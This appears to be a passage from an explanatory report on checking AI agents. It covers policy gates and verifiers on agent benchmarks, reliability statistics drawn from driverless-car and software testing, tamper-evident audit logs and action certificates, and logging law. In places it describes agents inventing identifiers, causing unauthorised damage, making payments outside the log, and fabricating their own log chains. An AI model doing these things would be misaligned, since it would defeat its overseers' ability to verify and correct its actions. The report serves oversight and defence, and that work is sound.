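Blocking a forbidden action is only useful to a customer if the agent then finds a permitted way to do the job. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examined this with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. In the gated version, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and checked it against the policy. After a rejection, it could try again.

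The main measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that end with the correct result and without any violation. With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of non-compliant actions, but hardly any tasks counted as safe successes.

| Model and tasks | Success without verifier | Safe success without verifier | Success with verifier | Safe success with verifier |
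|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero even without the verifier, so the table doesn't show that the verifier prevented the agents from succeeding safely. The measurable overhead was in computation, as the gated agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Part of that increase came from the planning step rather than the verifier.

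Many of the violations involved customer or order numbers that the model had invented. Sah and colleagues point out that a verifier that only reads text has trouble telling whether a number came from a tool. That may explain why the verifier intercepted 94 percent of the violations it was looking for but still let through runs that their auditing program counted as unsafe. They propose an exact check that rejects any identifier that no tool has previously returned. Also, after the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the last one went through automatically, although this happened in only 28 runs.

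### Results with stronger models

In August 2026, Dantas and colleagues knew of no independent replication of these figures and rated the certainty of the finding "very low". Studies with stronger models use other tasks and measures, so they aren't exact replications, but their results are more favorable to gates.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, placed four exact checks in front of an airline agent's tools. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and the gain was almost the same in a larger repeat of the experiment. With the much stronger GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. They did not repeat the GPT-5.2 test, and the 95 percent interval for its gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

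A gate can raise the success rate here because the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes. If the agent cancels a booking it should have left alone, the final database is wrong and the task fails. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent a chance to recover. In a retail test where the tools already enforced the rules, the gates added little. The checks varied greatly in accuracy. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked something, while another was right only 5 percent of the time.

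Other gates had a small drawback or none that researchers could clearly measure. Four models, including Claude Opus 5, completed 43 of 80 task runs with *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine that tracks earlier events, and 45 without it. Sankar and colleagues found that their gate reduced the share of customer-service runs with a policy violation from 9.7 to 5.6 percent across five Qwen models. For the largest model, the share fell from 6.6 to 1.8 percent, but that model also judged the violations.

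Strong models can also complete many tasks within strict limits. In *Permission Denied* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 79.3 percent of 82 coding tasks under a policy based on a US government security standard. Across all the models, 46.7 percent of runs in which the policy blocked something succeeded, compared with 66.2 percent of runs without a block. Harder tasks may lead to both blocks and failures, so this difference doesn't show that the blocks caused the failures.

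The near-zero safe success of the two small models is also not typical of current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on office tasks without a gate. They reached the goal in 89.2 percent of runs. In 11.4 percent of all runs they reached it but also caused damage that the user had not authorized, which leaves about 78 percent in which they reached it safely. A gate for these models has fewer violations to prevent, so its false blocks matter more.

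## Estimating reliability from tests and operation

The results for gated agents come from samples, such as 80 task runs or 389 attack scenarios, so they support only limited claims about future runs. In the simplest case, where a test has no failures, a short calculation gives the limit.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the payment assistant makes a wrong payment with probability p, independently each time. The chance that n payments in a row are all correct is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of p or worse can choose n so large that such an assistant would pass with a probability of at most α:

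(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

If α is 5 percent, ln α is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The tester therefore needs roughly 3/p failure-free trials for 95 percent confidence. For the tester to claim that fewer than one payment in 10,000 is wrong, the assistant must make 29,956 correct payments in a row. One user making ten payments a day would need more than eight years to reach that number.

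The 95 percent is the probability that an assistant that gets one payment in 10,000 wrong would fail the test. It is not the probability that this particular assistant is reliable, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

A good assistant can also fail the test. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the consumer's risk, which is the chance that an inadequate product passes, from the producer's risk, which is the chance that an adequate one fails. An assistant that gets one payment in 100,000 wrong is ten times better than the claim requires, but it has a 26 percent chance of making at least one mistake in the 29,956 payments and failing. If the tester allows one wrong payment, the test has to cover about 47,400 payments to keep the consumer's risk at 5 percent, and the producer's risk falls to 8 percent.

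### How far a car must drive

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same rule to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

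That is the best case. Estimating a fatality rate of this size to within 20 percent requires data from about 96 deaths, so the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show, before a car is released, that its fatality rate is low enough.

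By the same rule, a tester whose car completed California's required 50,000 driverless test miles without a crash could claim only a rate below one crash per 16,700 miles. Human drivers have one reported crash about every 526,000 miles, so the case for a permit has to rest mostly on other evidence.

Operators now have far more data than they did in 2016. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

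| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Chance is not a plausible explanation for so large a gap. Even with only three crashes, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 0.03 per million miles, still far below the benchmark of 0.21.

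Waymo produced these figures and announced them on September 24, 2026, but they use crash reports that a federal order requires, and outsiders can download the data. The figures for human drivers are less certain. For injuries, Waymo adjusts them upward because people do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters. Earlier peer-reviewed work by Kusano and colleagues, covering 56.7 million miles, found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all operators that report to the federal government, and its results are consistent with this finding.

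Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths and uses a national average that includes freeways. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. It claims in its safety case that its cars are safe enough, but does not treat the crash data as proof of this.

### Adding evidence from before the test

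The zero-failure rule does not account for anything an assessor knew before testing began, such as whether the car has a simple, verified emergency braking system, as in the Simplex designs. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The assessor assigns a starting probability to every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as results come in. But nobody can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and when failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on them.

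Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only one or two beliefs. It then considers every set of starting probabilities that agrees with them and uses the one that gives the claim the least support. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the RAND problem. Their assessor has confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, here a fatality rate 100 times lower than the human rate p. If there are no deaths in n miles, the worst case puts all of θ exactly at the goal and the remaining doubt just above p. The assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then

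θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If θ is 90 percent, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets the goal. Reaching 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the driving record has to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1. A record of 69 million miles without a death is enough, because a car that meets the goal would have a 99 percent chance of producing that record, while a car with the human death rate would have a 47 percent chance. If θ is 10 percent, the odds have to improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death, well above RAND's 275 million.

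Deaths sharply increase the mileage required. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet with 43 deaths and a claim that its death rate is 20 percent better than the human rate. The RAND method would require about 5 billion miles and two common Bayesian methods about 6.4 billion, while the conservative method requires 79 billion. Once deaths occur, the worst case puts the favorable 90 percent of the probability on a nearly perfect car, for which any death would be extraordinary, so each death is strong evidence for the unsafe alternative. By the same formula, a single death would raise the 69 million miles in the earlier example to about 1.6 billion.

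The saving in the favorable case depends on how the 90 percent confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the record of similar systems that passed similar verification. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for such records. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone who started with no opinion should expect the next success with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give 90 percent. But a success here means a car that causes about one death in 9 billion miles, and showing that for even one earlier car from driving data alone would take about 27 billion miles without a death. A well-verified braking system could also justify some of the confidence, though probably not a precise figure. The method does at least require the assessor to state that figure openly.

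### What the calculations assume

All these calculations assume the trials are independent. Suppose the test payments come in batches of 100, each with its own invoice layout, and the assistant reads a given layout either correctly every time or wrongly every time. The 29,956 payments then contain only about 300 independent trials, which is enough to support a failure rate below one in 100 but not below one in 10,000.

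In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) used the example of a nuclear plant's protection system to show that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long test. They therefore include doubt about independence in the conservative calculation. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), additional successes can then eventually lower an assessor's confidence if the prior evidence is weak. A long run without failures may mean that the software is good or that each test mostly repeats the last one, and more successes do not settle which is true if the assessor has little reason to favor the first explanation.

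Tests must also resemble actual use. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, because the company had driven too few miles on freeways. The figures therefore offered little direct evidence about the freeway driving that California stopped in November 2026. They also come from cities with almost no snow. For a software agent, as for a judge, the greatest difference between tests and actual use may come from an attacker.

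The tester also has to recognize failures. If the check on the assistant's payments detects only half of the wrong ones, 29,956 apparently correct payments support an upper limit on the error rate of only one in 5,000. Such faulty checks are common enough in agent testing to be a problem.

Because crashes are rare, some researchers instead count disengagements, which occur when a test car hands control to its safety driver or the driver takes over. Zheng, Lu and colleagues use them as a proxy for reliability when planning tests. Zhao and colleagues argue against using them as a measure of safety. A nervous driver may take over unnecessarily, and an inattentive one may miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. As the car improves, its driver may also pay less attention, which lowers the count without making the car any safer. Their objection is convincing for safety decisions, but disengagements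 can still help engineers plan further testing.

### What an update does to the evidence

The calculations also assume that the software stays the same. Developers update driving software regularly, and an agent's developer may replace its language model. Strictly, the earlier record then describes a different system. Waymo combines all its software releases in its crash figures because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. The combined figures are a reasonable measure of the service's overall effect on safety, but they are weaker evidence about the release now on the road, which the company evaluates separately before deployment.

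How much of a system's operating record still counts as evidence after an update depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 percent confidence that it matches human drivers, and then receives a software update.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
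|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is more than the original version needed from scratch, because the original version started with 90 percent confidence that it met the engineering goal. The new version starts with only the confidence that comes from its resemblance to the old one, and the worst case assumes that if it is worse, it is bad enough to make the claim false. Repeating the verification work on the new version could restore some of the original confidence and reduce the miles needed.

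Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much reliability the software could lose as a result. The way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes on record, and assume that the fix changed nothing, than to discard the record and restart the test. Suppose the assistant's first wrong payment is number 5,001. Restarting the test requires 29,956 correct payments, while keeping the record requires about 42,400 correct payments after the failure. If the test restarts after every failure, an assistant that gets one payment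 in 10,000 wrong has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, and if none of the fixes help, its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is 64 percent.

Developers can limit the risk by releasing a new version gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, which limits the amount of driving in each stage of deployment to what the evidence so far supports. Safe operation during that stage then helps justify the next one. The early stages still expose people to a system whose reliability is uncertain, but with fewer cars on the road.

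### Reliability too high to test

Some systems must be more reliable than any feasible test could show. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such software would fail once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years of testing with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

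Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen software run for t hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, the observer would need to have already seen it run for a billion hours without failure. They did not think the aviation target was unreasonable, because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

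Both papers rejected shortcuts. Engineers can fit a curve to a program's falling failure rate as they remove bugs, but Butler and Finelli calculated for one program that finding the last bug that mattered would take 340,000 years. Having several separately written versions vote helps less than one would hope, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Formal proofs about a model don't show that the model matches the real system.

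Butler and Finelli showed that testing takes far less time if a system handles few inputs and a tester can run each one quickly, an exception that matters for software agents. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of a million. A payment assistant is closer to this case than to flight software, since testers can run thousands of copies at once against simulated accounts. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a reply to their own paper, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests possible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is accurate and whether the check judges each result correctly.

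In 2011 they still considered their main argument valid, but they rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to it, because what an assessor can show depends on the system and the available evidence. They also objected to people using the argument to defend certifying aircraft software without a probabilistic case. They thought an assessor should admit to limited confidence instead of replacing the probability estimate with a list of good practices. They saw promise in estimating the probability that a program has no faults at all, because proofs and code reviews can support that kind of claim.

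*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an aviation document that offers no guidance on certain models for predicting software reliability, because the available ones did not give results that deserved confidence. The disagreement continued in a 2025 mailing-list discussion of the RAND report. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that the report cited neither of the 1993 papers, and the safety researcher Phil Koopman called its calculation dated. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini defending the report's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. The RAND figure is sound for that narrow case, and the later work mostly concerns what other evidence an assessor may add.

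### Errors over many steps

A low failure rate per action can still be too high for a long task. If each action fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n actions succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

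An agent that is 99.9 percent reliable per step completes 200 steps without an error only about 82 percent of the time. Butler and Finelli's flight software handles ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so its failure rate per input would have to be below 3 in 10¹⁵.

Real errors are rarely independent. With an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, a run of 200 steps contains 0.2 errors on average. If errors cluster so that each run with errors contains ten, 98 percent of runs are error-free. However the errors are distributed, at least 80 percent of runs are error-free, provided that 0.1 percent is the true average over steps in runs of this length. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it, so a run with an error can still end well.

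Testing whole tasks avoids assuming that steps are independent, though the tasks must still be independent of one another. To show that at least 99 percent of 200-step tasks succeed, a tester needs 299 successful tasks in a row, or 59,800 steps. Testing single steps to the standard that the formula requires would take nearly the same number of steps, and the result would hold only if the steps were independent.

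### Why a rate does not certify a payment

Suppose the assistant has passed its test and its true error rate is one in 10,000. A bank that processes a million of its payments should expect about 100 to be wrong. The bank can use this rate to decide whether to offer the service or how much money to set aside for refunds. But the rate is the same for wrong payments as for correct ones, so it is not evidence that a particular payment was correct. The conformal certificates for judges have the same limitation.

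An average error rate can also hide large differences between kinds of action. Suppose 99 percent of payments go to familiar recipients and only one in 100,000 of these is wrong. The other 1 percent go to new recipients, and 0.9 percent of those are wrong. The overall error rate is still about one in 10,000, but a payment to a new recipient is 900 times as likely to be wrong as one to a familiar recipient. Waymo's crash data show a smaller difference of the same kind. Injury crashes at intersections were 96 percent below the human benchmark, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48 percent below it.

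With separate rates for new and familiar recipients, the bank would know where to look first. But it would have to test each group separately, and even among payments to new recipients, more than 99 percent would be correct. To find the wrong ones, someone would have to compare each payment with what the user asked for.

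## Recording actions so that they can be checked later

A checker can compare a payment with what the user asked for only if information about both the request and the assistant's actions is still available after the run ends. An audit record is stored evidence from which someone can reconstruct an action and check it. Most software already keeps logs, but developers usually design them for finding bugs, so they may not contain enough information to settle a dispute.

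### Five conditions for a usable record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email for an employee. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have. An auditor then has five questions, and answering each depends on a different property of the record.

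| Condition | Auditor's question | What the record of the email needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The text, the recipient and the customer data that the agent read, not just the fact that it sent an email |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier attempts, blocks, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did the email comply? | Every fact that the company's disclosure rule mentions |
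| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the employee through the agent to any tool or add-on that supplied the data |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection that exposes later changes |

Lifecycle coverage is easy to neglect. Suppose a policy check blocked an agent's first draft of an email, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second version. A log that contains only the final email looks the same as the log of a clean first attempt. Even a fuller log can be ambiguous. If it shows no block, either none happened or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers at the start and end of each phase to resolve this.

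The paper also defines measures for each condition. Those for action recoverability include coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the share of necessary fields recorded for those actions. If an agent takes ten relevant actions and the log has nine of them, each with two of the five fields an auditor needs, coverage is 90 percent but fidelity is only 40 percent. A run counts as auditable if seven specific measures out of the ten, including these two, meet thresholds that the operator has chosen. The other three, such as the time it takes to verify the record, describe the quality of an audit and the resources it requires, not whether one is possible. The paper offers no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so a reader learns little from the label "auditable" unless the operator publishes them.

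### When one field is missing

An auditor who checks a rule against a record can find that the action complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record cannot settle the matter. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule requires a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the record can never settle the matter.

Suppose a company requires a person to approve any email containing customer data before its agent sends it. If the log format has no field for approvals, a run in which a manager approved the email and a run in which nobody did leave identical logs. No analysis of these logs can show whether the agent followed the rule, even with more entries in the same format.

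The proof follows almost directly from the paper's definition, which treats a rule as decidable only if every required field is present. That definition is slightly too strict, because an incomplete record can still settle some cases. For example, an email without customer data complies whether or not anyone approved it. Such a record cannot settle the case of the disputed email, because the complaint is that the email contained customer data.

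Developers should therefore base the log format on the rules before the agent starts work. For example, to check a $500 daily cap, the log must record the amount, recipient and date of every payment. This works only for rules that a program can test exactly. Nian and colleagues leave open how to handle rules that depend on meaning, such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer".

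### How far agents are from meeting the conditions

Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and reported 617 security findings, classifying 269 as critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. The scan measured security rather than auditability, but a tool that doesn't check its input is unlikely to produce a trustworthy record.

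The total is also uncertain. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on the assistant OpenClaw, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to trust its extensions.

Better records don't have to slow an agent down much. The same group's gate, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the tool, its arguments, its output, the time and the decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis identifies the program that made the call, but not the full chain back to the person who started the task.

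Nian and colleagues also tested what an auditor can recover without logs, for instance after someone pastes an agent's output into a report that drops the technical details. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so an auditor who has the keys can estimate which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens correctly. In a harsher test that stripped all agent identifiers, its accuracy fell to 21 to 25 percent. Other methods reached at most about 4 percent, but 21 to 25 percent is still far too low for assigning blame.

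For the disputed email, this technique might show which agent drafted the offending sentence, but not whether anyone approved it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three tools are their own and that they have not yet fully audited any system.

### A chain of five records

A tamper-evident record is one in which an auditor can detect later changes. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and each fingerprint in the chain covers both the current record and the previous fingerprint:

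hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

A toy hash function shows how this works. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the payment in dollars, and keep the last three digits. The first record starts from 0. Suppose the payment assistant makes five payments in one day:

| Record | Payment | Calculation | Stored fingerprint |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | $250 to the plumber | 7 × 0 + 250 = 250 | 250 |
| 2 | $40 to a florist | 7 × 250 + 40 = 1,790 | 790 |
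| 3 | $400 to the plumber | 7 × 790 + 400 = 5,930 | 930 |
| 4 | $80 to a grocer | 7 × 930 + 80 = 6,590 | 590 |
| 5 | $30 to a taxi company | 7 × 590 + 30 = 4,160 | 160 |

The third payment brought the plumber's total to $650, breaking the $500 cap. To hide this, someone changes the amount in record 3 to $200. An auditor recalculates each fingerprint from the record's contents and the previous record's stored fingerprint. Which check fails depends on how much the forger has rewritten.

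| What the forger changes | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The amount in record 3 | Record 3, where the auditor gets 730 but the log has 930 |
| Also the fingerprint of record 3 | Record 4, where the auditor gets 190 but the log has 590 |
| Also the fingerprint of record 4 | Record 5, where the auditor gets 360 but the log has 160 |
| Also the fingerprint of record 5 | None |

The toy function is easy to cheat, since changing the third payment to $1,400 would leave its fingerprint at 930. Real systems generally use a function called SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find a different record with the same fingerprint.

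### Where to keep the latest fingerprint

The last row of the table shows a serious weakness. Anyone who holds the whole log, including the company that runs the assistant, can alter it and recompute the fingerprints so that the chain is internally consistent. The forgery can be detected only if someone else has kept the original final fingerprint, 160, and compares it with the new one, 360.

The company therefore has to register its latest fingerprint with an outsider, such as a timestamp service, or have an independent party sign it. A signature made with the company's own key doesn't protect against the company rewriting the log, because the company can sign the new chain too. Nian and colleagues rank signed records above records that are only chained, but the ranking holds only if whoever might rewrite the log does not have the key.

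A company that lodges a fingerprint every midnight can still rewrite anything from the current day. It can also delete records 4 and 5, because the first three form a valid chain on their own. An auditor would notice the deletion only by comparing the log with a later fingerprint or a separate count of the records.

### Actions missing from the log

A hash chain protects only the records that exist. If the assistant makes the $400 payment through a website that the logging software doesn't monitor, the log's four records will pass every check even though none of them shows the payment.

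*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) prevents this by restricting which component can act. The language model only proposes actions, and a gateway allows or denies them. A separate program, the effector, carries out the allowed actions and is the only component with the credentials to do so. Before each action, the effector must send an entry to a recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgment.

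The record is complete if every change inside the system's boundary was recorded before it happened. This holds because every change requires the effector's credentials, the effector doesn't use them without an acknowledgment, and nobody can forge an acknowledgment without the recorder's key. For the payment assistant, the bank would have to accept instructions only from the effector. If the bank also accepted a password, and the assistant could find that password in a browser, it could make payments without a record.

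Recording first means the log can contain a payment that never happened, if the effector crashes after receiving the acknowledgment but before sending the money. The system therefore also has to record the outcome, and an auditor should treat an entry with no outcome as unresolved.

### Two designs for action certificates

In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang builds an action certificate from evidence gathered at five checkpoints. For the disputed email, they would work as follows:

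1. Before the agent sends the email, the governing software decides whether to allow it, warn, block it, simulate it first or require approval.
2. The software opens a certificate, to which it attaches all later evidence.
3. It records what the agent was assuming, for example that the recipient worked for the customer.
4. If the policy requires approval, the software waits for a person and records who decided and when.
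5. It records the result and closes the certificate.

The finished certificate describes the action and its context, including whether the destination is public and whether the agent used a company or a personal account. It also contains receipts from the software that ran the action, approval receipts, material for replaying the decision, and integrity data such as fingerprints. A blocked email gets a certificate too, as proof that the agent did not send it. This helps an auditor tell an email that the gate stopped from one whose records have disappeared.

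Each certificate also has a label that shows whether the software could hold the action for approval or was "observe-only". There are two more labels, one for decisions that another program enforced and one for runs that had no firm review gate. Without these labels, an approval that a manager gave after an email was sent might look like permission to send it.

Wang also measures completeness, the share of expected receipts that arrived. Receipts may be expected before the input, before the tool call, after the call and before the output. If all four apply and an observer supplies only the receipt from after the call, completeness is 25 percent. In a test of 96 runs on four kinds of platform, completeness was 51.6 percent, even though every run produced a certificate that the software could replay. The software also chose the expected response in every run, while a set of fixed rules did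 so in 58.3 percent of runs. Wang has not released the scenarios or the exact thresholds, so outsiders cannot check whether the test was hard.

Rhodes and Kang are stricter. Their system issues a certificate only if a run passes all of these checks:

- A valid contract, which specifies the permitted capabilities and time period, authorized the run.
- The gateway allowed each action that had an effect, and the action stayed within the permitted scope.
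- No effect followed from a denied action.
- The hash chain and signatures are intact.
- The inputs needed to replay the run match their fingerprints.

The system checks whether each action was authorized when it was taken. If a user revokes access at noon, a payment made at 11:59 remains valid, and one made at 12:01 fails.

Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on the probability that an attacker obtains a valid certificate for a run that breaks the guarantees. Leaving aside broken cryptography, which should be negligible, the limit is

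ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The terms are the probabilities that an effect is missing from the log, that a step uses an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. If each were one in 1,000, the limit would be 0.3 percent. The paper does not estimate these probabilities, because they depend on how well each operator manages credentials, software and clocks. The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder.

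A prototype of the system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run and rejected every altered or unauthorized trace in two sets of 10,000 trials. Rhodes and Kang explain that the rejections were inevitable because the simulated attackers had no signing keys. Replay assumes that the same inputs always lead to the same next step, which language model providers often don't guarantee.

Wang's design is easier to adopt because many companies run agents on platforms where they cannot insert a gate. For them, an accurately labeled certificate is better than none. But a certificate under Rhodes and Kang's rules supports the stronger conclusion that the gateway authorized the email before the agent sent it. Like Gabbay's proofs, neither certificate shows that the rules behind it were wise.

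### Two proposed log formats

A common log format would help an auditor who examines agents from many companies. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes an archive file that contains a chained log, an optional signature and a short program for checking them. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies which fields each record should have and when software should write it.

Both are Internet-Drafts, documents that individuals submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. They have no official standing. A draft lapses after at most six months, and under its standard notice, readers should cite it only as "work in progress". The label "Standards Track" on Sharif's draft refers to its intended status, which it has not attained.

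Stone's format has a gap that matters for payments. Its fingerprint covers the type of action, the tool, the time and the fee for using the tool, but not the tool's inputs and outputs. The amount and recipient of a payment are inputs, so a forger could change a recorded payment from $400 to $200 without changing any fingerprint, and the checking program would still report the session as "intact and unmodified". Stone left these fields out on purpose, so that software can shorten outputs and hide passwords without breaking the chain. Including a separate fingerprint of the inputs would have closed most of the gap.

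Sharif's format does include such a fingerprint, and its chain covers each record in full. It also distinguishes records written before an action from those written after. A denial has to be recorded beforehand, because a later entry cannot show that the denial stopped anything. For payments by high-risk systems, the draft requires one record before the payment and another after it.

Whether a chain is truthful also depends on who writes it. Stone acknowledges that an agent that controls its own logging can fabricate a consistent chain from the start, and recommends isolating the logger. Sharif lets agents without strong verified identities write their own records, but recommends that an independent component with its own key write them for other agents. Hardware attestation can help show which logging software was running.

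### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 19), as must organizations that use the systems (Article 26). As Stone notes, the Act does not prescribe a log format. A plain text file that its owner can edit could therefore contain all the required events and still be weak evidence in a dispute.

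These duties apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. Sharif's draft gives the original date of August 2, 2026, which EU legislators postponed earlier that year. An assistant that pays household bills is probably not high-risk, so its maker may have no duty under these articles. Other rules may still apply. Rhodes and Kang point to US brokerage firms, whose self-regulator, FINRA, discussed supervision and recordkeeping for AI agents in its 2026 oversight report.

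In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving systems. It requires vehicles to carry a data storage system whose safety records are available for oversight, according to UN News (2026). The regulation is not yet in force, but it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of the July 30 notice, a period that ends in January 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

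The recorder's main purpose is to help investigators reconstruct an incident. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that the data can show whether the driver or the system was in control, whether the car followed the correct fallback procedure, and how it signaled and braked. The regulation also covers images, which an April amendment to the draft made mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also lists changes to the data-recording requirements in the final June version.

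Seven seconds of recording is long enough to show an entire four-second lane change that ends in a collision. A car traveling at 20 meters per second covers 140 meters in that time. SAE International's earlier *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) advised recording 5 seconds before an event, as ordinary crash recorders do, and found no evidence that a longer period would change the outcome of a crash analysis.

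That may be true of the crash itself, but judging the car's decisions can require more. Suppose a car drives past road closure signs and hits a barrier ten seconds later. The required images would begin three seconds after the mistake. An illegal U-turn that causes no collision or emergency maneuver might not trigger the recorder, and investigators would then depend on whatever the operator chose to keep.

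### Privacy and storage

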